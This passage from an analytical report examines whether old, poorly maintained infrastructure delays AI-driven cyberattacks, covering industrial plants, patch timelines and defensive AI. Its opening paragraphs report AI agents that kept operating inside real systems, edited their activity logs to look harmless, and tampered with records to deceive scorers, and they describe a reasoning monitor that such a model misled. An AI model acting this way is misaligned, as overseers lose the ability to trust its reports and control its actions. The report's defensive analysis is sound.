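A third model, an internal prototype, stopped by itself when it realised that it had broken into a real system, but it carried on in most of the reruns. Gemini may be equally unreliable at stopping, but there is no public account of similar reruns that would test this. AISI has found mixed evidence about what its agents believed.

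The uncertainty affects how much we can infer about detection from these cases. A model that thinks it is in an exercise has little reason to hide from its victims, so a misaligned AI that knew the systems were real would probably be harder to catch. Even so, AISI's agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after people challenged it, and OpenAI's agents tampered with records of their own actions to deceive the scorer. Anthropic also found that one type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's statements about being in a simulation also misled the monitor.

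All these agents were trying to finish a test, which limited the damage. They had no reason to stay in a network once they had what they needed, or to interfere with the services it supported. The Hugging Face agents had enough access to do more harm than they did, but nobody knows whether they could have kept that access for months or caused a lasting effect they had chosen. The systems that all these agents are known to have entered held code, data and credentials, and there is no report that any of those systems controlled machinery.

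## Industrial equipment, outages and manual recovery

Power stations, waterworks and factories usually keep the computers that run their equipment partly separate from their office computers. An intruder who has broken into the office computers still has to get into the ones that run the equipment and then use them to control it. If this last stage is much harder than the earlier ones, the break-ins of 2026 are weak evidence that an AI could cause a blackout or contaminate a water supply.

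### Why machinery is a different target

A programmable logic controller, a small, rugged computer, typically runs each group of pumps, valves or motors. It reads sensors and follows a program that an engineer wrote for that site. Owners keep controllers for decades, partly because replacing one means stopping the machinery. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, notes that even testing or upgrading industrial systems can interrupt essential services. A waterworks may therefore leave a controller without updates for a long time to avoid interrupting the water supply.

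Many controllers exchange messages in a manufacturer's own format, which an outsider has to learn from manuals or by studying the traffic. This is a modest obstacle, because an AI can read manuals quickly and many older controllers execute any correctly formatted command, whoever sends it. Predicting what the command will do is harder. Opening a certain valve might drain a tank at one waterworks and do nothing at another, where engineers rerouted the pipe and never updated the drawings.

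Dangerous plants also have separate safety systems, which shut the process down if, say, the pressure gets too high. Some are computers and others are purely mechanical, and an intruder who wants to wreck the plant may have to defeat both. Staff can often run the machinery by hand, so they can recover in a way that a bank with a wiped database cannot.

Sabin points out that industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected messages, so even a failed attack may disrupt a plant. For an AI trying to stay hidden, this probably raises *c*, the chance that an attempt leads to detection, because a stopped pump is more noticeable than a log entry. For an AI trying only to cause disruption, the failed attempt might be enough.

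### AI in simulated plants

AISI's second cyber range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested in April 2026 could not finish it. AISI said at the time that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck among the ordinary computers in the range. A later version was the first model AISI had seen finish the range, which it did in 3 of 10 runs.

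If Cooling Tower's seven steps were equally hard and independent, the later version passed each about 84% of the time. The same assumptions give about 98% for The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. Cooling Tower was therefore harder per step, but its steps may have been larger, and some of the difficulty may still have come from the ordinary computers.

Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports on an October 2026 test in which AI models met every objective in eight scenarios that Booz Allen had set up in an isolated laboratory. Starting from a break-in at the edge of the network, the models reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. They found their way around industrial systems they had not seen before, changed course when blocked, and moved physical equipment.

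This is the best public evidence that the last stage need not take an AI months. But moving a piece of equipment is a much smaller achievement than ruining a particular plant, or keeping it at a harmful setting for weeks unnoticed. A consulting firm's test laboratory is also unlikely to contain decades of unrecorded changes.

Planning an attack is a separate skill, and some models are already good at it. The security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps to a given objective. Across 2,520 attempts at complete plans, three of the models succeeded about 90% of the time, according to Sabin. Three others that Frenos regarded as leading models succeeded 17.9% to 31.9% of the time, while the best publicly downloadable foreign model reached 36.2%. Frenos has not named the models, so outsiders cannot tell what the best three had in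 common.

Nobody carried out the plans, and the models did not have to discover how the plants worked. The test therefore gives an idea of what an AI could do with good records of a plant. An intruder who found complete, up-to-date engineering drawings would be in a similar position, but one who found outdated drawings might produce an equally convincing plan that no longer fits the plant.

The variety of equipment can slow an AI even when it knows a suitable attack. Researchers at the security company Forescout used AI to adapt a known attack from one model of controller to another. They succeeded, but they had to help the AI a lot, and the last stage cost more than $500 in AI use. When they tried to take the attack further, they ruined the controller. Most serious attackers could easily afford the AI use, but the need for expert help would be an obstacle for an AI working alone. In a live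 plant, ruining the controller would have ended any attempt at precise control, though it would have given a saboteur some of what they wanted.

Alias Robotics' *Inside the Dragos OT CTF 2025* reports that the company's own AI agent completed 32 of 34 challenges in a 2025 industrial security contest and briefly held first place. The challenges included analysing malicious software and recorded network traffic, so the result is evidence that the agent knew about industrial systems in general, but it did not have to keep a plant under its control.

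An accurate simulation would let an AI rehearse an attack, which would remove one of the three obstacles in the friction argument. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. To help defenders, its researchers used Claude to imitate attacks on the simulated plant in far less time than a human expert would have needed, according to Anthropic. An intruder would need a similar simulation of its target, and a small town's waterworks has probably never had one.

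### The Monterrey water utility

Outside the laboratory, an AI has helped an attacker find industrial equipment at a utility. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into nine Mexican government bodies and stole large amounts of data, using Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for much of the technical work. One victim was the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. In *AI in the Breach*, the industrial security company Dragos examined more than 350 files from that intrusion, most of them attack programs that AI had written.

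The attacker, who had shown no interest in industrial equipment, broke into the utility's office network in January and asked Claude to survey it. Within hours Claude had identified a server as a link between the offices and the industrial systems, and judged it an important target. Claude then researched the server's software and tried many passwords, but none worked. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker ever got into the industrial systems.

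Claude supplied knowledge that the attacker lacked. It could recognise the server from general knowledge, because other utilities use the same product for the same job. It did not need to know what would happen to Monterrey's water if a particular pump stopped. The intrusion therefore weakens the idea that ignorance of industrial systems will keep attackers away from them, but it does not show how well an AI would have handled the plant itself.

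Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) presents Monterrey as the case where attackers start to gain the knowledge they lacked. Dragos is more cautious, saying that current AI models make industrial systems easier for intruders to notice but give intruders no new industrial abilities. Dragos sells industrial security and would have an interest in saying the opposite, which makes its caution more credible. But the models used in Monterrey were already several months old when Booz Allen ran its laboratory test, and Claude never got far enough in Monterrey to show whether it could operate a plant.

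The attack stopped because Claude could not guess a password. If the utility had kept the factory password, as many victims in other campaigns did, the attacker would have reached the industrial systems without knowing what to do there, but with an AI that could explain it.

### What earlier saboteurs achieved

Human attackers have been trying to cause physical effects through computers for about twenty years. The table gives the outcomes of four of the best-known attempts.

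| Attack | Preparation or time inside | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered in 2010 | Years | Damage to about 1,000 centrifuges, by a common estimate |
| Ukraine's power grid, 2015 | 19 months | About 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours |
| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | About three years | Two shutdowns that the intruders did not intend |
| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | Months, at one of the sites | Some ruined control equipment, but no loss of electricity or heat |

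Most analysts believe the United States and Israel built Stuxnet, and The New York Times reported in 2011 that they had tested it on centrifuges like Iran's. This testing gave them an unusual advantage in tailoring the program to one site, and it required real machines as well as computers and engineers. More copies of an AI would shorten the programming but would not supply the centrifuges. Iran replaced the machines that Stuxnet damaged and went on enriching uranium.

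In Ukraine in 2015, attackers switched off substations belonging to three power companies. Crews drove out and restored the supply by hand. They could do this quickly because the substations still had manual controls that the crews were used to, so in this respect the old equipment helped the defenders. The companies had to run parts of their networks by hand for months afterwards.

Sandworm's second attack on the grid, in 2016, caused a 75-minute outage but may have been intended to do much more. The analyst Joe Slowik argued in 2019 that the attackers wanted to damage equipment when staff restored the power, and failed because of mistakes in their own program. Slowik inferred this aim from the program, and the attackers have never confirmed it.

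The Triton intruders got into the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant. In June 2017 they accidentally caused a shutdown, which engineers blamed on an equipment fault. They caused another in August, and investigators then found the malicious software. The safety system had worked as designed by stopping the plant when something went wrong. An AI experimenting on such a system would risk a shutdown and discovery each time it made a mistake, though the first shutdown suggests that one or two mistakes might not expose it.

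CERT Polska, Poland's cyber emergency team, reported in January 2026 that attackers had simultaneously hit more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Operators lost remote contact with the farms, but these kept generating electricity. At the heating plant, security software blocked a program that would have wiped data.

The friction argument assumes that what an attacker learns at one site may be wrong at the next. Many of the Polish farms used similar equipment, and companies in the industry often reuse passwords, so the attackers could repeat the same steps at many sites. Standard equipment with poor security is easier for an AI to attack than old, unusual equipment. Even so, the attackers reached 30 sites without cutting anyone's electricity. They may have only wanted to ruin the control equipment, or they may not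 have known how to do more.

### General knowledge and local knowledge

A more recent attack suggests that lasting damage may take less knowledge of the site than these cases imply. An intruder changed the settings of a refrigeration system at an Israeli food producer and destroyed its compressors. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system, partly because the replacement compressors did not match the originals. According to Help Net Security, which drew on a quarterly review by the security company Kaspersky, the attacker needed to understand refrigeration, but any refrigeration engineer would have known that the change would wreck the machines.

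An AI that has read engineering textbooks already knows much of what damages industrial machines. It might still have to learn what each control does, but it would not need months of observation to learn that a compressor cannot survive a certain condition. For some common machines, general engineering knowledge and a few facts about the site may be enough to cause damage. That damage would usually be limited to one machine or building, which is serious for its owner but well short of a national emergency.

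The Israeli case is unusual. Kaspersky's review of the second quarter of 2026 covers about 40 incidents at industrial organisations, only a handful of which reached the machinery. ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, deleted itself because of a coding error, and its makers had never finished the part meant to do the damage. Today's AI models could probably have found the error in minutes. They could also have helped with the unfinished part, but only the plants' own engineers would know whether the finished code would have worked there.

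An attacker can also cause physical harm without controlling any machinery. Researchers at SentinelLabs found a program called fast16, whose main parts date from 2005, that secretly altered the results of certain engineering simulations. Engineers who relied on those results would then build the errors into their work. Writing fast16 took expert knowledge of weapons design, according to Help Net Security. An AI with access to an engineering firm's office computers might try something similar, and keeping the firm's machinery on a separate network would give no protection.

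### The American water attacks of July 2026

The largest recent test of manual recovery came in July 2026, when attackers targeted more than 100 American water and wastewater systems reachable from the internet. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* reports that in some cases they changed passwords and settings, and operators could no longer monitor or control their equipment. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports that more than 30 of the systems were in Minnesota, where the attacks came within two days.

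The small city of Braham lost the use of its well and treatment plant. Staff noticed the fault, isolated the affected system, restored a backup and had the plant running again in 90 minutes. Nobody lost water, because the city's tower usually holds enough for two days, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. In Plymouth, the attack affected two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations, and staff switched to manual operation.

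Other places had more trouble. OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) reports that Maple Plain declared a brief state of emergency and that Clayton County, outside Atlanta, told residents to boil their water. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI says that some facilities lost pressure or flooded, but that officials found no evidence that drinking water had become unsafe. By the end of July the disruption was serious enough to make national news, including Lyngaas's *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (2026).

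Alec Davison, an analyst at the water industry's information-sharing body, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the attackers' methods were unsophisticated and that many of the controllers had weak passwords or none. Getting in and causing disruption therefore took little skill, as the argument from weak systems predicts. The attackers do not seem to have gained precise control of the water supply, but nobody has established that they wanted it. Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, interpreted the attacks as a warning from Iran, which would need to be visible but would not require poisoning anyone.

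It is unclear whether AI played a part in these attacks. In August, IC3's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a US government advisory, warned that attackers were using AI to write attack programs for a widely used family of controllers. An AI-assisted repeat of July's disruption would fulfil Horne's forecast, but it would be little evidence of whether an AI can run a waterworks.

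### The limits of working by hand

Manual recovery worked well in Minnesota partly because each town had somebody who could do it. But small utilities often share technicians, so manual recovery may not work for a whole region if an AI attacks many towns at once. As an invented example, suppose 30 towns rely on one technician, who needs half a day to restore each town, and every town's tower holds two days of water. The technician could restore four towns in time, and the other 26 would run out of water before help came.

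July's attacks reached fewer than one in a thousand of the more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems in the United States. An AI could try to attack far more of them because each extra attempt would take it little effort, while utilities cannot quickly train more operators. The number it could affect would depend on how many had controllers open to the internet.

Staff also have to know that something is wrong, because an operator who sees normal figures has no reason to switch to manual control. The Philadelphia Inquirer points out that an attacker might change a controller's program to hide a problem from operators, such as a dangerous level of a chemical. This has partly happened already. Help Net Security reports that since at least March 2026, attackers whom US agencies believe are linked to Iran have altered the figures on operators' screens at some American facilities. A technician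 who still tests the water by hand each morning would probably catch the problem, and a utility with old equipment may be more likely to employ one.

Running equipment by hand for long periods is tiring and takes more people than automatic control. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes Davison as saying the attacks forced utilities into "sustained manual operations". Staff who are opening valves by hand cannot search the network for the intruder at the same time.

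Some countries practise for such attacks in Locked Shields, an exercise in Tallinn where teams keep a simulated power grid running while an attacker is already inside. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, says that nearly all the participants are military and few work with industrial equipment in their usual jobs. Their practice would be useful in a national emergency, but the first people to respond at a town's waterworks would be its own operators, who did not take part in the exercise.

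### When an outage gets in the intruder's way

Fragile infrastructure also breaks down when nobody is attacking it, and an outage can harm an intruder as well as the owner. A power cut ends the intruder's connections, and restarting a machine may remove a malicious program running only in memory. An AI whose own computers rely on the same power supply has a further reason to avoid outages, but one that runs in a distant data centre can wait and try again.

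The best-known example is the shipping company Maersk, which NotPetya hit in June 2017. Maersk had about 150 servers that recorded who could log in to its network. The servers copied one another's data, so Maersk expected any one to be able to replace another, but NotPetya wiped nearly all of them at once. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2018 that one server in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it. The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, so staff carried the drive to Britain by air. Maersk then rebuilt its network in about ten days.

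If Maersk's offices often lost power, having a server offline during the attack took less luck than it seems. Suppose each of 150 servers is offline 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is offline when the attack comes is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 78%. If each is offline only 0.1% of the time, the chance falls to 14%. Unreliable power can therefore protect data against a program that spreads as fast as NotPetya, but it gives less protection against an AI that could wait for the offline server to come back.

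Maersk needed an offline copy, and the power cut happened to provide one. A company can get the same benefit more cheaply by keeping a backup disconnected from the network. Well-maintained infrastructure with offline backups would have protected Maersk better than an unreliable electricity supply.

Outages also draw attention, as the second shutdown did at the Saudi plant, but they draw less at a plant that often shuts down anyway. If a plant normally has one shutdown a year and an intruder causes another, an engineer who investigates one of them has a one in two chance of examining the shutdown the intruder caused, compared with one in 21 if the plant normally has 20. Frequent outages may therefore do more to hide an intruder than to expose one.

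### How one failure spreads

An ordinary equipment failure can have wide effects. In March 2025, a fire at the North Hyde electricity substation in west London cut off about 67,000 customers and closed Heathrow airport for most of a day. Britain's National Energy System Operator concluded in its final report, published in July 2025, that part of a transformer had failed, most likely because moisture had got in. Tests in 2018 had found high moisture in the transformer's oil, but the owner had not fixed it.

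Heathrow had two other connections to the grid, but its internal network was not set up to switch to them quickly, and changing it over took 10 to 12 hours. The investigators also found that electricity network companies generally did not know which customers counted as critical national infrastructure.

The failure of one neglected transformer was enough to close Heathrow. An AI that wanted to close the airport this way would have had trouble planning the attack from the substation's records alone, because the people who ran the network often lacked the relevant information themselves. But an attacker who disabled the transformer by chance would have done the same damage, so an AI that wanted disruption and did not care where it happened would not have needed to plan this attack.

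The investigators then published much of the missing information in a report. An AI can read every such report, so each one makes it somewhat easier for the AI to predict where the next failure would spread. The report also listed fixes for Heathrow and the network companies. Whether publication helped them more than it would help a misaligned AI depends on how quickly they make those fixes.

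## Whether old systems cost attackers or defenders more time

Old equipment and missing records slow down both the people who repair a system and anyone who breaks into it. These obstacles protect the system only if they delay the intruder longer than they delay the repairers.

David Chismon of the NCSC expects old systems to take up more of defenders' time than attackers'. His September 2026 blog post, which Martin describes, opens with a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. Like an attacker, a defender has to find something that works, but the defender also has to persuade everyone who might suffer if it goes wrong.

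"Political" here mostly means office politics. An engineer at the council who wants to install an update on the payroll server has to find out what else depends on the server, test the update, wait until after payday and get the finance director to accept the risk. An intruder who uses the flaw that the update fixes can skip all of this.

Chismon points out that defenders work on the same live systems they are trying to protect. An update might cut off remote access for staff, or a new firewall rule might stop part of the business. A failed repair can cause the disruption it was supposed to prevent, whereas an attacker may lose nothing when an attack fails. Some board members, he writes, would see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's computers and a botched repair that does the same, except that they would have someone to blame for the repair. Defensive work also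 often lacks a clear sign of success, so an automated tool can't check whether it has helped. Chismon therefore thinks a person must weigh each action and answer for it, which stops defenders from using AI as freely as attackers do.

The intruder faces only operational friction. The owner also faces adoption friction, and the two kinds of friction make each other worse. The less anybody knows about the payroll server, the longer the tests take and the harder it is to get approval.

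The argument fits an intruder who can fail or break things without hurting its own plans. An AI that wants to run a waterworks unnoticed for years would face much the same difficulties as the engineer, though it wouldn't have to coordinate through meetings. It too would be working on a live system without a clear sign of success, and an outage would hurt it as well. Chismon's imbalance should therefore be greatest when the attacker is getting in, and smaller when it is trying to control something precisely.

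Political delays can also shrink quickly when people are frightened, as they evidently did at the Dutch and Finnish agencies that took websites offline over the PHP flaws. Faster approval doesn't remove the delays caused by records that were never kept.

### Four dates

Four dates determine how long a flaw leaves an owner exposed: when someone finds it, when the software's maker publishes a fix, when the owner installs the fix, and when attackers first use the flaw. Owners are exposed from the first attacks until they install the fix, and the flaw does them no harm if they install it before the attacks begin.

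*M-Trends 2026*, a report from Google's incident-response business, Mandiant, estimates that in 2025 attackers first used a flaw an average of seven days before its fix came out (Kutscher, 2026). In 2018 the average was 63 days after the fix, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

The average alone doesn't establish Kutscher's conclusion that attacks now routinely come before the fix, though that conclusion may be right. If attackers first used nine flaws three days after the fix and a tenth 97 days before it, the average would also be seven days before the fix. The reported figure also covers only flaws that attackers used, which are a small share of all known flaws.

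A security fix is still useful after attacks have begun. Help Net Security describes a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, that at least two groups exploited before the fix was released and three more exploited afterwards. Owners who installed the fix promptly would have kept out the last three.

Owners have become slower to fix flaws that attackers have already used. Verizon's annual study of data breaches looked at how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with the flaws on CISA's list of these. They took a median of 43 days to fix a flaw completely, up from 32 the year before, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. They completely fixed only 26% of the flaws, down from 38%. The median presumably leaves out flaws that organisations never finished fixing, so the typical delay is probably longer.

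The security company Qualys, which supplied data for the study, reports a median of only nine days between detecting a flaw and fixing it (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). That figure seems to count each affected machine separately, whereas Verizon's covers the time until an organisation has fixed the flaw everywhere. Verizon's figure is more useful for judging the threat from an AI that checks every machine, because one unpatched server is enough to let it in.

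### A worked example

The table combines Mandiant's averages with Verizon's median. The owner who updates within a day and the waterworks that updates only at its yearly shutdown are invented examples.

| Case | First attacks | Installation | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers of 2018, typical owner of 2025 | 63 days after the fix | 43 days after | None |
| Attackers of 2025, typical owner | 7 days before | 43 days after | 50 days |
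| Attackers of 2025, very quick owner | 7 days before | 1 day after | 8 days |
| Attackers of 2025, waterworks with a yearly shutdown | 7 days before | About 183 days after, on average | About 190 days |
| Product whose maker no longer issues fixes | Any time | Never | Until the owner replaces it |

These sums mix a mean with a median, and the two come from different sets of flaws. Also, the first attacks on a flaw could be anywhere in the world, so any one owner may not be attacked until much later, or at all. The table is still a reasonable guide to the size of the delays.

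Neglect puts the typical owner 42 days behind the very quick one. To make up for that, the disorder in the owner's network would have to delay an intruder by at least that long. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of about 15 hours to take over AISI's Zero Energy network. If disorder made the same attack take ten times as long, it would take about six and a half days, far less than 42. The comparison is rough, because nobody was defending Zero Energy.

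The published medians don't separate industrial equipment from office computers, though industrial equipment is probably slower to repair. Some of it belongs in the last row, where the owner has no fix to install and delaying the attacker only postpones the problem.

For an AI that can choose its targets, the slowest owners matter more than the median. In Abbasi's data for 2025, 35% of the affected machines still had a flaw 28 days after CISA listed it, and no repair was expected for 9%. At that rate, if 1,000 machines shared a flaw, an AI that took four weeks longer than expected to make its attack work would lose 650 of them as targets and keep 350. Such delays would protect owners who update but do little for those who don't, such as a council with an eight-year-old server.

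Updating also matters less than these figures suggest, because most breaches don't start with a software flaw. According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw. Flaws were the most common way in for the first time in the study's 19 years, ahead of stolen credentials. But an organisation that installed every fix on the first day would still be open to an intruder with a stolen password.

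### After the intruder is inside

Fixing a vulnerability does not remove an intruder who has already used it. After that, how soon somebody notices the intruder matters most. Kutscher gives a median of 14 days between break-in and discovery in 2025, up from 11 the year before. Some of the shorter intrusions were probably discovered because a ransomware gang announced itself, so the median may overstate how quickly defenders detect intruders. For espionage, the median was 122 days.

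The longest intrusions involved routers and similar network devices, which usually can't run security software. Intruders using a program called BRICKSTORM hid on such devices for nearly 400 days, and the program often survived attempts to remove it. Many organisations delete their activity logs after 90 days, so by the time they discovered the breach they had no record of how the intruders got in. Devices that can't run security software help intruders much as neglected servers do.

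Fourteen days is plenty of time to steal files or cause disruption, but much less than human saboteurs have needed for precise physical effects. Sandworm worked on the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid for 19 months, or about 580 days, though it did not necessarily spend all of them inside the target networks. An AI that did the same work in half the time would need about 290 days, which is longer than the typical spy stays hidden but within the time BRICKSTORM's users did. Missing records could still give defenders the advantage over an AI with this kind of aim, if they added several months to its work and somebody was watching.

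### Why a fix can help an attacker

When a software maker publishes a fix, it also tells attackers that a flaw exists and roughly where to look. Owners who install the fix quickly are safer, but the rest may be in more danger than before. Adkins and colleagues cite researchers who reproduced hundreds of known flaws from public information, which suggests that slow owners now have little time.

The software industry tries to protect owners who are slow to patch by delaying publication of a flaw's details. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that researchers usually keep a flaw private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a fix if one comes sooner. The median time to patch in Verizon's data is 43 days, so the typical owner would finish about two days before the end of that 45-day period. An AI that could work out the flaw from the fix would not have to wait for the details,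 and Anthropic warns that models like Claude Mythos Preview greatly reduce the time and cost of exploiting flaws.

This arrangement is worst for legacy systems. An old version of a program often contains the same faulty code as the current version, but its maker may publish a fix only for the current one. That fix then reveals a flaw that the old version will always have.

Each fix also adds work for the people who install it. Abbasi reports that the number of flaws in Qualys' records, counted once for each machine affected, rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Organisations closed more flaws in 2025 than ever before, but the number still open at 28 days grew from 31 million to 184 million. Some of the growth may come from Qualys scanning more machines, and the company sells automated repair, so it benefits from the conclusion that people can't keep up. But the nine-day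 median held steady, which suggests that organisations had more to fix and weren't simply working more slowly.

Verizon's researchers suggested that this may be the "speed of light", or upper limit, for repairs that need human checks and approval. Chismon's argument would explain why such a limit exists. Owners were already behind on repairs before the models of 2026 arrived, and AI seems to have had little to do with the trend so far. Verizon's researchers attribute the rise in exploited flaws more to the backlog of repairs than to AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), and Kutscher doesn't consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches.

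### AI on the owners' side

AI also helps the people who fix software. Linux's developers fixed a thousand or more flaws in one month, and by November major technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update, according to Martin. If this continued, widely used programs might eventually have few serious flaws left for attackers to exploit.

The best-documented effort is Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to help them secure their own software. Within weeks, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find two versions before.

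Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to fix, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report fewer. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) calls it "weird" that maintainers had fixed so few and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details.

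Anthropic's answer was partly that it was still early in the 90-day period. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked the public records after nearly five months. Anthropic then had 26,153 findings. Its ledger listed 202 of them as fixed, while its dashboard listed 421. Garrity, whose company sells information about vulnerabilities, puts the share fixed at 0.8%. That figure is unfair to the maintainers because it includes flaws they hadn't been told about. Anthropic had reported only about 2,500 of the findings, and maintainers had fixed between 8% and 17% of those, depending on which count is right. The share in May was 14%, though that counted only serious flaws. The extra time had not clearly raised the share fixed, perhaps because many of the reports were recent.

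The danger is also smaller than the number of findings suggests. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude called 91.5% serious, while the maintainers called only 51.3% serious. An owner who trusted Claude's ratings would spend a lot of time on minor problems.

In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found that the Mythos model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but could not establish a similar jump in finding them. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, spending on looking for flaws had also risen sharply, and older models might have found many of the same ones for the same money.

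The ability that clearly jumped is exploiting flaws, which attackers depend on more than defenders, who mostly need to find and repair them. Defenders also benefit, because exploiting a suspected flaw shows that it is real. Epoch AI expects this to save staff a good deal of checking.

Epoch AI also reports that the model found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. Curl's maintainers had already run other AI tools on the code, so this is some evidence that well-maintained software can have few flaws left for an AI to find. Abandoned programs have nobody to find and fix their flaws in this way, and attackers may focus on them more as popular software improves.

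### Owners who can fix their own code

Organisations that own the faulty code have done better. In the British government's trial of AI on its published code, the nine organisations fixed every critical weakness they identified, and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre found no sign that anyone had exploited any of them. Anthropic reports that businesses fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a product based on one of its public models, and it says they were this fast partly because they were repairing their own code.

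The trial was a favourable case because the code was already public, so the departments could show it to an AI company with little extra review, and because they had staff who understood it. The AI could follow a weakness from one service into another, which ordinary scanning tools could not. Even so, staff had to put the repairs through the usual process, and the centre concluded that "Finding isn't the same as fixing". The next phase will cover the departments' unpublished code.

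The NCSC's annual report also mentions Project DROMOS, a government pilot that began with a four-week plan and grew to cover live systems. According to Martin, it found "hundreds of potential security issues" in those systems. Live systems are closer to the ones that worry Horne, but the number of issues doesn't show how long the repairs took.

Letting AI make the repairs as well would remove most of the delay. Martin reports that Chismon doesn't think AI is ready for this and advises starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising reports of new threats for human analysts, and judging each form of automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The council's payroll server would do badly on predictability, because nobody knows what depends on it, and on reversibility if nobody has tested the backups. So the systems that most need quick repairs are among the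 least safe for an AI to repair.

Mathematical proof might let defenders avoid the race to patch, because a program proven safe from a particular kind of misuse needs no urgent repair against it. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI could reduce the work of formal verification, proving that a program has a stated property, enough to make it practical for ordinary software. Verifying one small operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs first.

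A proof covers only the property someone has stated. It doesn't stop a hospital from leaving a password in a public file, and owners still have to install the proved version. A proof would be especially hard to produce for the payroll server, because someone would first have to specify what its software should do.

### The NCSC's advice

The NCSC published new advice on 1 December 2026, the day AISI announced the Zero Energy results. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC tells organisations to disconnect anything that doesn't need to be online and to update what remains "within hours (rather than days)". It also tells owners of internet-facing legacy systems that cannot be updated, scanned or monitored to plan to replace or remove them, and to assume until then that somebody may already have broken in.

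Updating within hours leaves little time for the testing that Chismon says defenders need. In Verizon's study, the median organisation had 16 flaws to fix that attackers were already using. If one urgent update in 50 breaks something important, an organisation that installed 16 updates without testing would have about a 28% chance of at least one breakage. Neglected networks most need quick updates, but perhaps one update in ten breaks something there, which would raise the chance to about 81%.

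An owner can protect a legacy system by disconnecting it, which requires neither a fix nor any knowledge of the program's code. But someone has to know that the system exists and who relies on it. An engineer who disconnects the payroll server may discover on payday that the pension provider used that connection. Disconnection also gives much less protection against an AI that already works inside the organisation.

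The NCSC warns against reading the Zero Energy result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation. But it says it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that don't meet its basic standards. It expects defenders to be able to detect such attacks, but detection helps only if they respond in time. It also says any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

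NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* looks ahead to 2028. Martin reports that the agency expects China and Russia to use AI routinely in their cyber operations by then. RUSI judges that attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in legacy technology at scale.

Downloadable models will probably match the latest models' hacking ability during 2027, according to advice that KBY Technologies describes. Many of the British government's legacy systems had no fully funded repair plan in 2024, so some may well still be running then.
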